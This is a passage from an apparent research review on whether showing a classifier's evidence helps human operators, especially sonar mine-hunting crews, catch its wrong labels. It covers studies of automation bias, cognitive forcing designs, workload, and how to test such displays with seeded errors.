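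The clearest evidence that transparency can make operators worse at catching errors comes from a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues on managing several uncrewed vehicles. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency increased automation bias, lowered correct rejections and reduced sensitivity, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong. Better judgement of correct advice therefore cannot explain why participants agreed with the automation more often. Researchers in the same community have found both better and worse discrimination with similar tasks, so a navy could not assume that its own display would help without testing it.

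### Explaining the aid before the task

Reasons can also be given outside the display. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told 72 students in advance what a collision-avoidance aid took into account: the distance at which the ships would pass, the length of the detour and the rules for ships meeting at sea. A similar aid in an earlier experiment did not take the rules into account.

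The students rejected the aid's wrong advice 32% of the time, about twice the 15% in the earlier experiment. This is encouraging, but the new explanation may not be the reason, because the participants were different and the aid also had a new formula. Each student also received only four wrong recommendations. The students were still very poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice, following 72% of the correct advice to turn and 68% of the wrong advice.

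The second experiment was the ship navigation study in which showing the aid's confidence had no overall effect on compliance. There was also no clear benefit when right and wrong advice are considered separately. Students who saw the confidence followed 76% of the correct advice, compared with 75% for those who did not see it. They also followed more of the wrong advice, 61% compared with 51%. Both differences could be due to chance.

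Compliance with the aid fell from 81% to 73% to 64% as the encounters became harder, and the aid was wrong more often in the harder encounters. Students without the confidence figure therefore probably had a rough idea of when the aid was likely to be wrong.

### What an average gain can hide

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) pooled results from earlier experiments in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Pharmer and colleagues report that, in the pooled results, transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions and increased dependence on the aid. They describe the effect on accuracy as large in one passage and small to medium in another, so its size is unclear from their account.

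Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* was less favourable. It pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not rule out an average gain, particularly if transparency helps in some tasks and does harm in others.

Even a reliable gain in average accuracy would not show that operators catch more errors. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, and an evidence display makes operators 5 percentage points more likely to accept its correct classifications but 20 points less likely to reject its wrong ones. Overall accuracy would rise by 3.75 points (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20), even though operators would miss many more of the aid's errors.

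### Heat maps and verbal warnings in naval tasks

Two groups of researchers have studied explanations in simulated naval work, and neither found a clear benefit. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) describes tests in which operators classified high-resolution sonar images for mine hunting without help, with a classifier, or with a classifier and heat maps. The heat maps did not improve the classifications and slowed responses. Half of the operators still thought the maps had some use, which is a reason not to judge an evidence display by whether operators like it.

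A related paper, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, reports the same outcome and lists the measures as the probability of classification, the probability of a false alarm and the time taken. These measures describe the final classifications, so they cannot show how often operators accepted the classifier's correct labels or how often they accepted its wrong ones.

This task is the closest to the sonar example, and the result is a good reason not to have operators study heat maps. But heat maps cannot show missing features, and a mine hunter hardly needs help to notice a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a row stating that the shadow has no straight edge would help operators catch errors.

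In *The Burden of Communication*, Dikmen, Li and colleagues (2020) asked pairs of people to build a picture of the contacts around a simulated ship. Pairs with automated support classified fewer contacts than pairs without it. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the automation's limitations, and the number of classifications fell further. *The Burden of Communication* suggests that the extra information may have confused people or changed their priorities.

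This comparison is between two experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed to the lower count. The lower count could also mean that people took more care over each contact. The result is still a useful warning, because operators who spend longer on one contact have less time for the others.

### Why people agree more when they see the reasons

People may treat an explanation as a sign that the aid is competent, regardless of what the explanation contains. If so, they should trust the aid more and accept more of its advice, both wrong and correct. In Tatasciore and colleagues' study, students' trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 on a five-point scale, but the students accepted no more wrong plans. Gegoff and colleagues found that transparency raised hits without affecting trust. Neither result fits this idea well, although Bhaskara and colleagues' result might.

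Chan's participants also seem to have distinguished fairly well between the aid's analysis and its decisions. With the fullest display, they rated its ability to analyse information more highly, but their trust in its decisions did not rise significantly. The analysis was always accurate, while the decisions were right only 70% of the time. A more direct test would give some people a well-written explanation that contained no useful information. If they accepted as much wrong advice as people given a real explanation, the appearance of competence would be a likely reason.

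Another possibility is that people don't check the evidence. Correct rejections dropped with Gegoff and colleagues' more reliable aid. They were also lower, and decisions were quicker, when Tatasciore and colleagues' program was highly confident. Both findings are consistent with people not checking, but quicker decisions alone don't show it. A graph of the finished calculation also saves time for someone who checks it properly, because they don't have to do the arithmetic.

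Response times in Chan's experiment, however, suggest that participants who wrongly accepted the aid's advice were not just accepting the label at a glance. They took an average of 51 seconds with the lights alone, 47 with written reasons and 30 with the fullest display, while correct acceptances took only 24 to 27 seconds. But there were only 23 to 35 wrong acceptances per display, and the times varied enormously, so a few very slow responses could have produced the high averages.

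Chan suggests that people who have read an aid's reasons may feel they need a stronger argument to overrule it. That would explain why they took longer to reject its answers when they saw written reasons. If so, people could read the evidence carefully and still trust the aid too much.

Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether people failed to check the evidence or checked it but did not understand it. Eye tracking, or a display that hides each piece of evidence until someone asks for it, would help distinguish these possibilities. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured how often people verified an aid's advice, which is more informative than measuring accuracy alone.

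The remaining explanation, which fits the largest experiments best, is that people agree more because the evidence helps them recognise correct advice. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, students accepted about 72 of every 100 recommendations with the low-transparency display and 75 with the more transparent one, while the program was right on 75. Almost all the extra recommendations they accepted were correct, so it would be misleading to call this over-trust.

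People can confirm correct advice from such displays more easily than they can refute wrong advice. They can accept a calculation if every step agrees with the map. But if the aid has not accounted for something, they must notice that it is missing and work out whether it changes the answer. In Chan's task, the aid's reasons did not include the missing information.

### A test of labelled missing features

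None of these experiments isolates the effect of labelling a feature as absent or not assessed. The displays did not increase correct rejections, but they mostly showed what the aid had counted in favour of its advice. The result may not hold for a display that puts the evidence against a label directly beside it, because an operator who sees "straight-edged shadow: absent" does not have to notice the missing feature unaided.

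Labels might not help, because operators could use the number of missing features as a rough confidence score and reject every contact with more than one or two. Correct rejections would rise, but hits would fall and d′ might stay the same. People who saw low confidence scores behaved in much the same way.

An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same contacts, scores and observed features, but showing only one group the missing features, each labelled "absent" or "unassessed". Some correctly classified contacts would also need missing features, since real mines do not always show every listed feature. Otherwise, participants could score well by rejecting every contact with a gap. The harmless mistakes in the vehicle task served the same purpose. A third group could see "missing" for both absent and unassessed features, to test whether knowing the difference helps operators.

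### How far the results apply to trained operators

Like sonar operators, the students in the vehicle task had limited time, an imperfect aid and several pieces of evidence with different weights. But every mission had a right answer that they could calculate from the screen, usually in less than 15 seconds. A sonar operator with a blurred image may be unable to tell what a contact is, however carefully they study the list. Displays that help people check arithmetic may be less useful when the evidence is uncertain.

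The choices also differ, because Plan B was right whenever Plan A was wrong, so finding a mistake usually led to the right answer. An operator who rejects the label "mine" still has to decide whether the object is a rock, debris or something else. Chan's participants chose among three identities, and when the aid's label was wrong, they replaced it with another wrong label about 3% of the time with each display.

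The students also had much better feedback than a navy could provide. They learned after every mission whether the program had been right, and it was wrong on a quarter of them. An operator at sea may wait days for a diver's report, or never get one. When errors are rare and feedback is limited, operators have fewer chances to learn what a wrong label looks like. Gegoff and colleagues' results suggest that operators may then be less likely to reject a wrong label, but the statistical evidence is weak.

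A student can also assume that the graph shows what the program calculated. The evidence listed beside a neural network's label may not show what the network calculated, so an operator has to judge both the label and the evidence. None of the vehicle experiments required this to the same degree.

Trained operators could do better or worse than students. Experienced operators know what a mine's shadow should look like from each angle, so they may notice that something important is missing when a student would not. They may also have other intelligence to check the label against. But they may be busier, and they may check less after a long run of correct labels. The TADMUS officers were experts, yet the one whose eye movements researchers analysed seldom looked at the evidence module until asked why an assessment might be wrong.

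Tatasciore and colleagues say that studies of experts doing realistic tasks have generally found better performance with transparency. These include *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, in which van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. They also include Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which used a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant.

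These studies give some reason to think the benefits are not confined to students, but a navigator who understands a traffic situation better is not necessarily better at rejecting a wrong label. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that experts often supervise a system or monitor a situation instead of answering isolated recommendations. They also advise care in applying transparency to tasks with tight time limits, such as navigation.

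The most relevant evidence for contact classification comes from Helldin's experiment with defence personnel, Chan's with laboratory staff, and the mine-hunting tests with operators. Helldin found that performance improved but took more time and effort, Chan found gains only when the label was correct, and heat maps brought no gain in the mine-hunting tests. The studies used different kinds of explanation as well as different people, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to expertise. A navy would need to test its own operators on its own sensors, with enough wrong labels to measure how often operators correctly reject them.

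## Choosing what to show under time pressure and workload

An operator who handles forty contacts an hour has 90 seconds for each. If every contact comes with a list of twelve expected features, the operator has 480 feature states to read each hour, which takes eight minutes at one second each. If the display shows only three decisive features, and only for the eight contacts that the software has flagged as doubtful, reading them takes 24 seconds.

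| What the operator reads in an hour | Feature states | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve features of all 40 contacts | 480 | 8 min |
| Three features of all 40 contacts | 120 | 2 min |
| All twelve features of 8 flagged contacts | 96 | 1 min 36 s |
| Three features of 8 flagged contacts | 24 | 24 s |
| The same 24, plus all twelve features of 4 unflagged contacts | 72 | 1 min 12 s |

The 24-second plan leaves 32 contacts unexamined. Suppose the classifier mislabels eight of the forty and the flags pick out five of those, so that nothing on the screen prompts the operator to check the other three. An operator who rejects 80% of the wrong labels they examine would catch an average of four errors an hour, compared with 6.4 if they examined every contact.

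The last plan adds four unflagged contacts that the software picks at random. With three errors among 32 contacts, the sample has only about a one in three chance of including an error in a given hour. The sample would catch few errors, but if divers later identified the sampled contacts, the crew would learn how often unflagged labels are wrong.

Contacts do not arrive evenly, so the eight minutes of reading in an hour can be concentrated in short periods. If ten contacts appear within two minutes, reading their 120 states takes all of that time and leaves none for the sonar images.

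### All the features or only the decisive ones

A shorter display is not always quicker to use. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) asked 142 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles. One group saw only the map, the figures and the alerts. A second group also saw a graph of the system's final score for each quantity, and a third saw those scores with the calculations behind them.

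| | No graph | Final scores | Scores and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

Students who saw the working had more on the screen but decided about four seconds faster than those who saw only the final scores. They could check a sum by reading it, while the others probably had to redo it. At forty decisions an hour, the decisions would take 13.3 minutes with only the final scores and 10.5 minutes with the working as well. The group with no graph was quickest, but its task was easier because the other two groups also had to judge whether the graph was accurate.

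Wang and Lau found a similar trade-off with four levels of detail in a display for directing search and rescue. People decided most accurately but most slowly with the least detailed version. The most detailed version caused the highest workload, and workload was about equal across the other three.

A designer who needs to save space should therefore probably drop whole features before dropping the reasons beside them. "Absent: clear view, edge irregular" takes longer to read than "absent", but the operator does not have to go back to the image to check how good the view was.

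The choice of features matters as much as the number. The three features that contribute most to a label usually all support it, so the display could instead show the strongest evidence for the label, the strongest evidence against it, and the unassessed feature most likely to change the decision.

A fourth row should show the combined effect of the other nine features, since weak evidence adds up. If those features were independent and each multiplied the odds of a mine by 0.8, together they would multiply the odds by about 0.13.

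### Always visible or on request

Designers can also let operators choose when to see the evidence. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an aid that was right on 80% of missions. The fuller display was always shown in some missions, never shown in others, and available on request in the rest. When students requested it, it appeared without delay and added little clutter.

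Students chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Of the 88 students in the second experiment, 21 never chose it and 12 chose it every time.

Being able to choose the fuller display did not make students more accurate. In the first experiment, they accepted 92% of correct advice when the display was always visible, 91% when they could choose it, and 88% without it. How often they correctly rejected advice did not differ significantly between the three arrangements in either experiment.

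The students wanted more information on the missions they found harder, which they rated 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. This is sensible, but it's a weak defence against a classifier's worst errors. A wrong label with a high score and a clear image looks like an easy case, so an operator who opens the evidence only for hard cases will probably leave it closed. The TADMUS officer in the eye-tracking study had a similar habit.

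Higher stakes did not help much either. When Tatasciore and colleagues warned students that a wrong choice would cost them more money, the students chose the fuller display on 40% of missions instead of 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students also reported a higher workload when they had to choose a display, although that part of the experiment had half as many missions. In the second experiment, which measured workload after every mission, the difference was not significant.

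Letting people request extra information may suit other tasks better. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people asked for it on 68% of trials. These people decided faster than those who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate.

An operator can also ask for a check that does not depend on the aid. In Loft and colleagues' experiment on decision risk, participants could accept a small penalty to verify the advice with a calculator. When the stakes were high, they used the calculator more often and rejected more wrong advice. With a more transparent display, they used it less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Reading the display is a poor substitute for an independent check if the display and the label come from the same faulty calculation.

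One compromise for a sonar display is for the software to open the list when it finds a reason to doubt a classification, and otherwise leave it closed but available. Because the software can check all 480 states even if the operator reads only 24, it should flag a contact for a decisive absent feature or a poor fit to every class, as well as for a low score. It would still miss misclassified contacts that have a high score, a good fit and no important gap in the evidence.

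### Labelled absences, rival classes and confidence for each feature

Leaving an absent feature as a gap takes up no space and adds no reading time, but the operator has to notice it, as with the missing rain symbol in the vehicle task. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments with this type of graph and found that it raised hits, sensitivity and speed and lowered workload, but did not raise correct rejections. Unlabelled gaps are a plausible reason that correct rejections did not rise, but this has not been tested.

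Showing every absent feature could become a nuisance, because correctly classified contacts have absent features too. If each of the 32 correct labels in our example hour has two absent features, the screen will show 64 harmless "absent" rows. Operators who keep seeing "absent" beside correct labels may learn to ignore it. The display could give a full row only to a feature whose absence at least halves the odds that the label is correct, and group the others as "two minor features absent". It should keep this group separate from features that the software never assessed.

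The TADMUS module allowed an operator to read only the case for the favoured class, and showing rival classes side by side prevents this. However, twelve features for two classes fill 24 cells for each contact, and a third class raises that to 36. Leaving out features that fit all the classes about equally well would remove much of this material. With two classes, a likelihood ratio already contains the comparison, so one cell showing "× 8 for mine over rock" can replace two.

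The side-by-side graphs in the vehicle task did not increase correct rejections, perhaps because the calculation behind both sides left something out. Sonar operators might benefit more from such graphs, because the same correct finding can support one class and count against another.

A confidence score beside the label takes a second to read, but the earlier experiments showed that it may add little to what operators can see for themselves. A score beside every feature would show which features have low confidence. From "Straight-edged shadow: absent, 0.55", an operator could learn that the software could barely judge the edge. But this would also add 480 numbers an hour, and the operator would have to work out how each one affects the label.

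The evidence on showing a system's uncertainty is mixed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), written for the Australian defence department's science organisation, reviewed five experiments. In one, people understood the situation better when the display showed an automated system's reasons and predictions, but not when it also showed the system's uncertainty. Adding uncertainty information made one system seem easier to use and another harder.

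It would be simpler for the software to account for doubt in the weight of each feature, so that an uncertain "absent" counts for less. The display would then need to mark a row "uncertain" only if the opposite reading would change the decision.

### What the displays cost in practice

Researchers usually measure the demands a display places on people by timing their decisions and asking them to rate their own workload. Many also measure situation awareness, which is how well someone knows what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

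*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, by van de Merwe and colleagues, is the broadest review, covering 17 studies from before 2021, mostly on military tasks. With greater transparency, workload rose in only two studies and otherwise stayed the same or fell. Of the nine studies that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and the others found no effect. Results for response time were mixed. When people had to evaluate an aid's proposals, the task closest to accepting a contact label, some studies found faster responses, one found slower responses and one found no difference.

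Bhaskara's five experiments showed no clear effect on response time or workload. Showing the system's reasons generally improved performance, but in some cases adding further information made it worse. The point at which more information hurts performance seems to depend on the task, and neither review gives designers a number of items to use as a limit.

Despite these results, the extra information may still add to people's workload. Twelve of the 17 studies tested non-experts, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, for example, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students among three versions of a display for monitoring a ground robot. They found no significant differences in workload or situation awareness, but with about 15 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

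A more worrying result comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, in which Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 US Army aviators on four simultaneous computer tasks. Automation could take over based on a model of their workload, and in half of the sessions a display explained what the automation was doing and why. With this display, the aviators had a higher workload, managed several tasks less efficiently, and monitored the systems less well. They were also worse at understanding and anticipating the situation.

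Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the reasons for an automation takeover by default and showing them on demand or in selected phases of flight. This advice does not transfer directly to an evidence display, because a sonar operator needs evidence to decide whether to accept a label, while the aviators could do their tasks without reading why the automation had taken over. The results are still a good reason to test an evidence display while operators perform their other duties.

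These aviators may have differed from the students because the graph saved the students some arithmetic, whereas the aviators had more to read and little to stop doing. The results for nuclear operators in a study by Skraaning and Jamieson fit this pattern. According to the van de Merwe review, their workload fell and they responded faster when information about the automation appeared beside the plant components it concerned and in spoken messages. In another experiment, the information was on separate displays, and the operators detected fewer problems and checked the system less. That experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the location of the display may not fully explain the results, but putting the evidence beside the sonar image is still the safer choice.

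Time pressure reduces the benefit of even a good display. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used the vehicle task with limits of 25 and 12 seconds. With the shorter limit, people used the advice less accurately and caught fewer of the aid's errors. Tatasciore and colleagues later concluded that transparency does not seem to offset the harm from time pressure or from doing another task at the same time. Reading a list of twelve features at one second each would take the full 12 seconds.

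Hurried operators may also rely more on the label. Rieger and Manzey (2020) cite earlier research suggesting this, and note that people using an aid often do worse than the aid would alone. Designers should therefore plan and test a separate version of the display for busy periods. If operators have to ignore parts of the full list, they may skip the rows that count against the label.

### Making operators judge first

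A cognitive forcing display makes people think before they can accept the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Some had to ask for the advice, some had to make their own decision before seeing it, and some had to wait for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations.

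Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a navy might see less benefit in the operators who most need it. The participants were not trained operators and did not have to handle a stream of contacts. They may also have followed wrong advice less often because they became more likely to reject advice in general.

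Operators at sea have little time to wait. A 30-second delay on all forty contacts would take 20 minutes of every hour. Delaying only the eight flagged contacts would take 4 minutes. An operator could use the delay to examine the image, but the display cannot ensure that.

Asking for the operator's judgement first has a clearer benefit, because disagreement then becomes a warning that does not depend on the classifier's confidence. If there are only two classes, and the operator and the classifier each classify 80% of contacts correctly with unrelated errors, they will agree on 68% of contacts and be correct on 94% of those. The other 32%, or about 13 contacts an hour, need another look. Both will be wrong on 4% of all contacts, or between one and two an hour, with no warning. That number will be higher if murky images mislead both of them.

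Judging a contact before seeing the aid's answer requires a full unaided judgement. During practice missions without the aid, Gegoff and colleagues' students took an average of 17.5 seconds to reach a correct decision. At that speed, an operator with forty contacts an hour would spend 11.7 minutes judging all of them first, or 2.3 minutes judging only the eight flagged ones. Judging only the flagged contacts saves most of the time but gives up the independent warning on the other 32.

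People may also stick to their first answer, as some TADMUS officers did. An operator who has entered "rock" might reject a correct "mine" label to stay consistent. To reduce this risk, the screen could prompt operators to record features before they choose a class. An operator who has recorded "shadow edge: irregular" has looked at the shadow but has not yet committed to a class.

A milder design would interrupt only people who need it. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display carefully. Detecting inappropriate trust requires knowing which advice was right, which a sonar crew rarely learns during a watch. The software would therefore have to rely on test contacts with known identities.

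### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI. The person considers a possible answer, and the machine provides evidence for and against it without making a recommendation. The TADMUS evidence module worked in much the same way, except that the system also had its own assessment. Miller argues that people who receive a recommendation have less reason to examine the evidence.

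Gegoff and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2025. Every student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Two of the three groups had a graph in both sets of missions and also judged whether it was accurate.

| | With recommendation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all students | 89% | 85% |
| Right choices, students with a graph | 91% | 86% |
| Time for a correct decision | 16.1 s | 17.4 s |
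| Right about whether the graph was accurate | 93% | 94% |

Students judged the graph better when they had no recommendation, which supports Miller's argument about attention. But the improvement was only one percentage point, and their choices were less accurate without a recommendation. The graph significantly improved choices only when there was a recommendation, although Gegoff and colleagues had expected it to help more without one.

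The delay was small, since an extra 1.3 seconds per contact adds up to 52 seconds an hour at forty contacts an hour. The loss of accuracy is harder to accept, because four percentage points would mean between one and two more wrong decisions an hour.

Here too, overall accuracy can hide a change in how many errors people catch. A fair test of evaluative AI has to compare the two conditions only on the 17.5% of missions where the system recommended the wrong vehicle.

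The experiment was also an incomplete test of Miller's proposal. Students saw the same graph for both vehicles, rather than proposing an answer and asking for the evidence on it, and the bars made it fairly easy to work out which vehicle the system favoured. A sonar display that listed the weights for and against "mine" would have the same problem, because most operators could guess the hidden label. Without the weights, they would have to judge the strength of each feature themselves.

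Removing the label would also leave the classifier's mistakes in the evidence. If a detector has wrongly marked the shadow as straight-edged, an operator who trusts the list of evidence will be misled whether or not the label is shown.

A navy could hide the label only for flagged contacts and reveal it after the operator answers. This would limit the extra work to eight contacts an hour and still show the operator the classifier's label before the final decision. The design is reasonable to test, but its benefit is still a guess.

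### Testing a display before use

A test should include wrong labels on ambiguous, contradictory and abnormal contacts, because a display can help with one kind of error but not another. It should also include some correct labels that look suspicious. Experimenters can mix these cases in with ordinary recorded contacts.

| Seeded case | What should help the operator |
|---|---|
| Wrong label, with a decisive feature absent | The row that counts against the label |
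| Wrong label, with the decisive feature not assessed | The gap, which should prompt another pass |
| Wrong label with a score above 0.9 | The evidence, despite the score |
| Object of a class that the classifier does not know | The warning that no class fits |
| Wrong label that only a seabed chart contradicts | Information outside the list |
| Feature marked "observed" that is not there | The sonar image |
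| Correct label with two features absent | The weights, which still favour the label |

Participants should be trained operators, and they should practise until their results stop improving. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students using the fuller display in the first 50 missions did no better than those without it. In the last 50 missions, the students then using it accepted more correct advice, had higher sensitivity and decided faster. A short trial with beginners might have led a designer to abandon a useful display. Finding professionals is difficult but possible, as the 24 aviators and the 34 navigators recruited by van de Merwe and colleagues show.

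Each operator should use both displays, with different but equally difficult contacts on each, and half the operators should start with each display. They should also handle their usual radio traffic and reports. To measure situation awareness, experimenters should pause the simulation and ask factual questions. In one study covered by the van de Merwe review, this method showed a benefit that participants' ratings of their own awareness did not.

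When testing displays, the number of wrong labels matters more than the total number of contacts. A test needs about 290 wrong labels for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct rejections from 70% to 80%, if every decision is independent. With 24 operators, that is about 12 wrong labels per operator for each display. A classifier that mislabels one contact in five would produce 12 errors in 60 contacts, or an hour and a half of work.

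Testing is much harder when targets are rare. If one contact in 100 is a mine and the classifier labels a tenth of the mines as rocks, one contact in 1,000 is a mislabelled mine. At forty contacts an hour, an operator would see one every 25 hours and need 300 hours to see 12. Adding more mislabelled mines shortens the test, but operators who keep finding them will look harder for the next one.

Two tests can address this better than one. The first would include many seeded errors and measure whether operators can use the display. The second would be a long watch in which errors are rare. If 24 operators each stood a four-hour watch with 160 contacts, two of them mislabelled mines, they would face 48 mislabelled mines in all. That rate is still about 12 times the realistic one, and the margin of error would be at least 13 percentage points, but the test could detect a collapse in checking.

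The results should give hits and correct rejections separately, with correct rejections broken down by type of error and by label. Requests for another pass should have their own count, because they are neither acceptances nor rejections. The times for rejecting wrong labels should also be reported separately, because an average over all decisions would hide them. Before it sees the results, the navy should decide how much worse it is to accept a wrong label than to reject a correct one.
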